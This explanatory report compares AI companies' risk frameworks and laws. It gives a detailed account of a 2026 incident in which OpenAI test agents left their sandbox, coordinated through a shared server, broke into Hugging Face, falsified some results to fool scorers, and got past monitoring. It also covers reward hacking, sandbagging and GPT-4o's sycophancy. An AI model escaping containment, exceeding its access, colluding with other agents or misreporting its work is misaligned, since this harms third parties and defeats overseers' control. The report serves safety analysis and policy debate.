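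There are reasonable arguments for some of this. The leverage rule treats a government bond like a risky loan, which can discourage banks from trading government bonds just when the market needs buyers. Banks also complained that they couldn't plan for stress tests whose models they weren't allowed to see. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and asking for comments on them and on each year's scenarios. In February 2026 it decided not to change the capital requirements that depend on the tests until it had considered the responses.

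Publishing the models will let outsiders look for what is missing from them. An economist who had read the 2022 scenario with Silicon Valley Bank in mind could have spotted the problem in minutes. But banks will read the models too, and if a model understates an asset's risk, every bank will have a reason to buy more of that asset. The banks that do will all be exposed to the same error.

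## What do AI risk frameworks cover, and what rules decide what they leave out?

AI companies publish the risk frameworks that determine which dangers they test for, so outsiders can look for what is missing. The first appeared in late 2023. By June 2025, more than a dozen leading developers had one, after signing commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for the most severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new legal requirements. When OpenAI (2026) released the governance framework in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The table also includes California's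 Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

| Document | Dangers it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
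| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that undermines human control |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control; other systemic risks that the company identifies |
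| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades its developer's or user's control |

All six include chemical and biological weapons. They differ most over manipulation and over what a model might do on its own.

### How much harm counts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of the kinds in the table. For financial damage, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is therefore more than a hundred times higher than the law's.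 OpenAI's governance framework uses almost the same figures as SB 53, though it mentions deaths and not injuries.

OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. But a high bar can miss harms that are individually small. Suppose criminals use AI in 400 separate frauds that cost $500 million each. The total of $200 billion would meet OpenAI's definition if somebody added up the losses, but no single fraud reaches the $1 billion that SB 53 requires for one incident. The single-incident rule has a practical basis, since a regulator can investigate one incident, but to keep a running total it would have to collect data on hundreds and decide how much of each loss to blame on AI.

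SB 53 also excludes harm from information a model provides if much the same information is publicly available, and harm from lawful activity by the federal government. Both exclusions make a developer's responsibilities easier to define. The second also means that a developer need not assess what the government might lawfully do with a model.

The EU's AI Act, which the code of practice helps companies follow, defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it must be one that could significantly affect the EU, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies that sign the code must assess the four named dangers and look for others. The code lists examples that might qualify,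 including risks to public mental health and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. A risk is more likely to count if it would spread quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse, but none of these is required.

This definition is the broadest in the table and the only one that refers directly to the kind of amplification that made bank losses so destructive in 2008. However, each company decides which additional risks to assess, and OpenAI's governance framework lists only the four named in the code.

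### Five conditions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most useful of these documents for understanding omissions, because it includes the rules OpenAI used to choose which capabilities to track. A "tracked category" is a group of capabilities that OpenAI tests for at each covered release and prepares safeguards against in advance. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

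A risk counts as plausible if somebody can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. This rule excludes dangers that people suspect but can't yet trace step by step. It exists because without a pathway, nobody knows what to test. The rule doesn't require the harm to be likely, which is an improvement on the approach at the IMF, where staff ignored Rajan's warning because they thought the danger improbable.

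To meet the "measurable" condition, OpenAI must have or be able to build tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This condition can exclude a danger because it is too hard to test for, much as models in other fields leave out mechanisms that are too hard to model. It makes it harder to include dangers that depend mostly on circumstances outside the AI model, such as how many people rely on it or what other safeguards exist. It also makes it harder to include sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, because a model that does this well makes the test results unreliable. OpenAI needs some such rule because its safeguards start when a model crosses a threshold, and without a test nobody can tell when that has happened.

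Nuclear weapons show how strong this condition is. OpenAI tracked them in 2023 but stopped in 2025, although a nuclear attack could be severe. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles, especially the difficulty of getting fissile material. These obstacles are a good reason to think the risk is lower, but secrecy is only a reason to think that OpenAI can't measure it.

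An outcome is "net new" if people could not have caused it with the tools available in about 2021, before they had access to the most advanced AI. The rule excludes familiar dangers that AI makes only slightly worse, so that developers can focus on those their models affect more. But an old kind of attack still counts as new if AI lets a different sort of person carry it out, or makes it possible at a larger scale or lower cost.

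The fixed date is sensible. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, ten releases that each raised a risk by 10 per cent would all look harmless, but together they would make the risk 2.6 times as large. OpenAI allows itself one exception. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

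Under the last condition, a harm qualifies only if people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. The reasoning is that if a harm builds up slowly, governments and companies have time to respond, so a developer doesn't have to prevent it. In 2003, five years before Lehman failed, Borio and White described the danger of a credit boom, and regulators could have required banks to hold more capital at any point in between. By OpenAI's test, the growth of bank debt was neither instantaneous nor irremediable, so the condition would have excluded it. This condition is the hardest of the five to defend, because it assumes a response that institutions often fail to make, and it applies to the slow risks that critics most often accuse the frameworks of missing.

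### Why persuasion was dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. A model would be rated "High" if it could persuade as effectively as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, which OpenAI thought "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". It would be rated "Critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

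In April 2025, OpenAI removed its persuasion category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change as meaning that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would instead rely on measures including limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of influence operations.

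Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI measures severity in lives and dollars. A manipulated election may cause no deaths and no measurable financial loss, so it can fail to count as severe however much it matters. The EU's definition includes harm to society as a whole, and manipulation is one of the four risks named in the code. Manipulation therefore reappeared in OpenAI's governance framework a year later, but only in outline. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and has no capability levels for manipulation like those it has for weapons and cyberattacks.

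Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its own. The two companies were building similar models and could read the same research, so they probably differed more in how they defined a risk worth tracking than in what they thought the models could do.

### Models that act on their own

OpenAI put some of the risks that failed its conditions into "research categories". It promised to develop threat models and tests for these, and to share summaries of what it learned where it could. They have no thresholds of their own. Besides nuclear and radiological weapons, there are four:

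- long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which means surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it

All four concern what a model might do itself, whatever its users want. In 2023, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as a category and would have rated a model "Critical" if it could copy itself out of the company's computers under the security of the time. OpenAI split this category in 2025. It kept self-improvement as a tracked risk and moved long-range autonomy and replication to the research list because the threat models for those two were not yet mature enough.

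They still had some influence on the rules. For example, OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy was to require a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) if the model reached "High" in any tracked category. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical assessment of the new version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category whose threshold directly triggers such safeguards. A model that was good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would not have crossed that threshold.

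Timing also limits what the framework covers. A model at "High" needs security controls during development, mainly to protect it from theft and tampering. Safeguards against misuse apply before outside release, and those against misalignment apply before large-scale use within the company. Safeguards against the model's own dangers must be in place throughout development only at "Critical". OpenAI can choose to apply the framework earlier if it expects a severe risk. In the governance framework, OpenAI says its process covers models it has released, and internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around oversight.

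This makes sense if danger comes mainly from users, because a model without users can't help a terrorist. It makes less sense for a model that takes actions itself. During an evaluation the model is already running and may have access to tools, and its testers may have switched off its usual refusals to find out what it can do.

### The industry's reasons for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains why the industry body's members include only some risks in their frameworks. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper describes frameworks as especially valuable for a risk if AI adds significantly to it, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible route to that harm, and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI's list of criteria is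 similar but also includes whether the risk can be measured.

The Forum reported an emerging consensus on three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covered at least two. One attraction of these areas is that people in different countries generally agree they are dangerous, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. Choosing risks this way makes it easier to agree on common standards, but harder to include dangers that governments disagree about, such as political manipulation.

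How companies look for risks also affects which ones they find. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" might use AI to cause harm, and it acknowledges that AI frameworks concentrate on misuse more than safety rules in other industries do. Aviation safety, for instance, is mostly about accidents. An analyst who starts by asking what a terrorist would want is likely to find ways a model could help terrorists, and may never consider accidents. The Forum included autonomous behaviour among its three areas, but noted that there were no established methods for assessing it.

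Agreement between the companies is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI based its five conditions partly on Meta's framework and draws on the Forum's advice when it assesses risks. If several companies use the same list because they borrowed it from one another, their agreement counts as only one check of that list. The Fed, the IMF and the banks had similarly relied on the same risk managers before 2008.

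### What happened to the search for unknown risks

OpenAI called the list of risk categories in its 2023 framework "almost certainly not exhaustive". One of the framework's five main elements was a continual search for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The company's Preparedness team had to look for these and argue for adding new categories when it found any. The team also had to send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board, which gave it a regular way to raise new concerns with them.

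Aleksander Madry, who led the team, made the same commitment in a statement to the US Senate. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he called "paranoia" a guiding principle and explained that careful tests of what comes naturally to check can still miss something important. OpenAI also ran a public contest to find less obvious forms of catastrophic misuse. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the company offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models, and it later described the contest as part of the search for unknown risks.

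In its sample scorecard for reporting results, OpenAI listed unknown unknowns alongside cybersecurity and the other categories, and rated the risk "Low". The ratings were only illustrative, but nobody can meaningfully rate a danger that hasn't been identified. A more useful scorecard would have recorded how much the team had searched for such dangers and what it had found.

The 2025 version has no equivalent. OpenAI still reviews its tracked categories periodically and the whole framework at least once a year, and it consults outside experts. The research categories help with risks that the company has already thought of. But the framework doesn't assign any team to look for new kinds of risk, and it no longer includes the monthly report. The list of changes at the end has twelve entries, including one on giving less priority to safety drills, but none on the removal of the search. Zvi Mowshowitz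 warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this list was incomplete.

OpenAI's staff may well have kept searching without publicly promising to. The Frontier Model Forum reported two months later that "some developers" were researching unknown or emerging risks, partly by studying how people used their models after release. A written duty still matters because someone can ask whether the company has carried it out. At the IMF, nobody had a clear duty to follow up on Rajan's warning.

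The Forum suggests using its four features to decide whether a newly found risk belongs in a framework. If the risk is slow or reversible, the same rules that left it out before can exclude it again.

### How much the frameworks miss

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. One criterion was whether a company clearly justified leaving risks out, and others concerned open-ended searches for unknown risks.

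The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. Failing to look systematically for unknown risks was among the most common weaknesses. OpenAI deserves some credit for explaining its exclusions, since it published its conditions and gave reasons for demoting nuclear weapons and dropping persuasion.

These grades are for documents, which may omit careful work that a company does or include promises that it doesn't keep. The overall score also depends on which criteria the graders chose and how they weighted them, so the finding about unknown risks is more informative than a difference between, say, 20 and 25 per cent.

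The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only emerging risks from the most capable systems, but it still has chapters on eight kinds of risk. Three of them (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control) roughly match the Forum's areas of consensus. Some companies also cover a fourth, manipulation. Company frameworks mostly leave out the other four, which are AI-generated content and crime, unreliable systems, effects on jobs, and effects on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

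Published lists of AI risks also have large gaps. For the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues (2024) collected 777 risks from 43 documents and sorted them into 23 groups. The average document mentioned about eight of the groups, or 34 per cent. The most comprehensive covered 70 per cent, and nearly a quarter of the documents covered less than 20 per cent. Most of the documents were academic or policy classifications, so the gaps aren't confined to companies' lists.

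The repository's figures on timing matter more for models that act on their own. About 65 per cent of the risks arose after a model was deployed and only 10 per cent before, with the rest unclear or unspecified. A company that used this literature to choose its tests would naturally concentrate on what happens after release. But the counts measure how often people have written about a risk, not how large it is, and the repository omits risks that nobody has published.

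### The case for leaving things out

Developers can reasonably reply to these comparisons that crossing a threshold can delay a release or stop development, which is so expensive that a company will accept it only for a few serious dangers. If a company applied the same rule to every biased answer and factual mistake, it could never release anything or, more likely, would weaken the rule until it no longer stopped anything. The Forum compares this narrow scope with nuclear energy and finance, where regulators also reserve special precautions for exceptional risks.

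The companies add that other policies cover harms outside these frameworks. For influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. This is plausible, since a single political message may look harmless and a campaign may become visible only across thousands of messages. But monitoring starts after people begin using the model, and OpenAI has not stated a level of persuasive ability at which it would withhold a model.

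The reply is therefore a good argument for having few thresholds, but it doesn't justify watching only a few risks. Keeping a risk under study takes a few researchers' time and delays nothing. OpenAI's research categories are meant for this purpose, and they don't require a risk to meet all five conditions. OpenAI could have moved persuasion there in 2025, as it did with nuclear weapons, but it removed persuasion from the framework altogether.

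## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face incident reveal?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. The harm came from the kind of test OpenAI runs to find out how dangerous its models are and what safeguards they need before release.

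In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server and then found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

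*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of the incident's scale. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few agents refused, but over 90 per cent of the 533 active on the board during the attack took part, even though their written reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their task.

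In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answer to any task within hours of finding one another. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had got the answer by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

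OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message on the server, asking for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue |
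| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI's security staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the test, traced the break-in to its agents and announced it |

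The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came more than seven weeks after the first sighting by staff. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, not knowing that its own agents were responsible.

### The assumptions behind the test

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse before a model is released outside the company, so a model that would never have outside users needed few of them. Similarly, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that the EU's incident-reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model.

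OpenAI had switched safeguards off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. But that reason justifies removing only the safeguards that would distort the measurement. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person when the agent attacks the wrong target does not change the score. OpenAI later found that giving agents the standard instructions and surrounding software from its products could make them more than a hundred times less likely to attack its infrastructure during the test.

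The most damaging assumption was probably that the test runs were independent of one another. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. If they work separately, about ten get out, and each of those has to discover everything else it needs alone. If they can leave notes, one success is enough for every agent that reads them. A cooling system with two pumps has a similar weakness if one flood can disable both. At Hugging Face, after one agent found a way to get data out and another confirmed it, hundreds of others started using it.

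The agents also cooperated in ways that an analyst would not expect from separate runs each trying to pass its own test. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiter" agents that looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail, but whose results helped the others. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with much more time.

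OpenAI's tests measured how well agents could find flaws, in an environment designed to give them no direct connection to the internet. The agents could reach an internal server that supplied them with software, and that server could reach the internet. OpenAI had tested this arrangement and in July described it as "highly isolated", but the isolation depended on the server having no flaws the agents could find.

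The last assumption was that OpenAI was already watching its riskiest work. Its main tool for this was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The technical report says that monitoring had historically concentrated on coding. That choice makes sense if the main worry is an assistant with access to the company's real code, and if a model being tested cannot reach anything outside its test environment.

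OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors it ran over the old records. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

The records that monitors read may not be reliable either. OpenAI reports that, as far as it observed, the agents' attempts to falsify their actions never affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7 per cent. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a record other than these transcripts. The falsifications Wijk's team found were small, obvious trials meant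 to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

### What OpenAI concluded

The "central threat-model implication" in OpenAI's technical report is that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction, moves step by step, or is limited by how much one attacker can attend to and coordinate. A group of agents can keep going from one task to the next, share what they find, and combine weaknesses that look minor when assessed one at a time.

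This is mainly advice to organisations that might be attacked. The incident also has lessons for developers, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents in a test it was running. OpenAI plans to address this with stronger isolation, wider monitoring and clearer rules for stopping a test.

The report is less convincing when it calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, because none of these was rare at OpenAI. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI trains its models to be persistent because hard problems require it. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

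The three causes also reinforced one another. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task will eventually explore its surroundings, which is how many agents found the board. The behavior began outside hacking tests. On 8 May an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files and tried to break through the server to reach them. The first message on the board came four days later, from an agent that needed a protein database.

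### Was the mechanism known?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that experts and benchmarks had already shown that AI models could carry out such an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company network, a task that would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had seen Sol find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Epoch AI concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

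The argument relies on results that existed before the incident, so it is less affected by hindsight than most claims of this kind. But it covers only what a model can do if it tries, and Epoch AI treats the models' choice to attack as a separate and important matter. There was some earlier evidence on that choice too. The UK institute had recently described a model that received an impossible hacking task by mistake and tried to get into the test's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Cheating on tests more generally, known as reward hacking, had been a familiar problem for at least a decade.

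Coordination between separate runs had not been measured in the same way. A benchmark that scores each agent separately can't show what a thousand of them would do together. OpenAI had the evidence in its training records but examined it only after the incident. It found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during a training run that helped produce the research model. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training in which agents learned to delegate work to one another through an official tool.

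Some training had also rewarded breaking into systems to complete a task. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. The reward made similar behaviour more likely.

Researchers had written about both internal use and groups of agents. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, warned that companies could use their most capable systems internally with little outside scrutiny, because most rules and safeguards apply when a system is released. It proposed extending safety frameworks to internal use. Its main scenarios were AI research that runs out of human control and a small group that uses AI to gain power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in February 2025 by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, listed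 unwanted cooperation between AI systems as one of three main kinds of failure.

The parts of the mechanism had therefore been published, but in different places, much as economists before 2008 modeled bank runs and the whole economy separately. OpenAI's framework listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research categories, so neither could be grounds for stopping a test.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, goes further and calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had expected. Some of those predictions were too broad to identify which server to watch, but they gave anyone who took them seriously a reason to check whether supposedly separate runs could exchange messages. OpenAI could have checked this without knowing anything about Hugging Face or the server's flaws,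 and one of its teams had seen this happen in May.

### How the warnings got lost

OpenAI has published little about the team that saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. It says the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. By then, the staff who responded to the alert on 27 June also knew about the board. They had traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route through the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

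In July, the leaders therefore treated the incident as a break-in to a server. Their staff closed the route the agents had used, removed the shared login details, rebuilt the server and told its manufacturer about the flaw. These were sensible software repairs, and they happened to erase the message board. But they left the model unchanged, and it had been in training while the board and the internet access were available. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet.

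OpenAI's explanation is that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security. A security engineer who sees an unauthorised account looks for the flaw that let someone create it. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, asks why the agent tried to create it and whether it would try again. Nobody considered the two questions together. The British financial authorities had a similar problem before 2008.

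There may also have been pressure to continue the tests. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives months before the incident. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

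Reporters look for warnings that turned out to be right, so these emails alone don't prove much about OpenAI's judgement. The alert of 27 June is stronger evidence because it concerned something already happening, staff had correctly identified the cause, and the remedy was to pause a test. Senator Josh Hawley, who sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident, called it reckless to continue testing after the company had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

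OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it has since written new rules on who can stop a test. Whether staff will use them depends partly on how safe they feel raising concerns. The company later fired safety staff who had helped investigate the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in October three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI responded with a memo and a public statement. The dispute doesn't establish why they were fired.

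### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders and giving them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, but it set the terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents cooperated or hid their actions. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They were free to describe the scope of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. They state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

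There was too much material for the investigators to read themselves. The message board alone had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators had to give much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents under study, and could not rule out that the agents doing the reading were deliberately deceiving them.

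Despite this, the count of agents is fairly reliable. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. Their account of the agents' motives depends much more on which passages the AI readers selected.

The account of the incident also changed as the investigators received more data. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied the much larger set only for the third. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" at that point. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned,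 the public would have had a noticeably different account.

Jackson and Ford object most to the company under investigation choosing the investigators and deciding what they saw. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. They say this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

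OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact instructions the agents received, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In Wijk and colleagues' summary, the agents were to use only the intended flaw and would fail if they used another method. Mowshowitz found little in the report about how OpenAI made its decisions or about its safety culture.

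The outside team could not supply that either. Its scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI ran its own investigation. The sightings in late May came before the period it could examine, and the alert that finally stopped the test came after that period. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's statements and what its employees have told reporters to understand why staff let the test continue in June.

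## How have surprises changed AI threat models and laws so far?

The Hugging Face incident is one of at least four surprises that have led a government or an AI company to change its rules. The earliest involved the European Union's AI Act, whose first draft had no rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

### A law organised by use

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by intended use. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as choosing whom to hire, and leave most others alone. A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme because it has no single use. A small firm that built a hiring tool on another company's model, for example, would have had to show that the training data were suitable, although only the model's developer knew what the data were.

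The gap was visible early. Eleven months before the draft, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a single model that could write, translate and answer questions. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the EU to cover general-purpose systems. The same month, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) warned that every product built on such a model inherits its defects.

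EU governments at first moved the other way. Under a draft they discussed in November 2021, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself have brought it under the act. France proposed some duties for these systems in May 2022. On 18 November, the governments' ambassadors agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to them and to settle the details later. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later. Legislators were therefore already considering rules for these systems, but ChatGPT made the question urgent, and they began writing duties for the models themselves.

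The European Parliament proposed such duties in June 2023. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers, and the talks nearly stalled. Negotiators reached a deal in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If the model poses a systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risk, secure the model and report serious incidents.

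The act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. The number of operations is easy to check but only roughly indicates what a model can do, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

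These duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That was 44 months after ChatGPT and more than six years after GPT-3. Some of the delay was deliberate, to give companies time to comply. Legislators kept the rules for particular uses and added a chapter on models.

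### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explained that OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

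Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores 0.77 in total and the flattering one 0.63. If approval counts for four-tenths, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the honest one 0.68, so training now pushes the model towards flattery even though only the weighting has changed.

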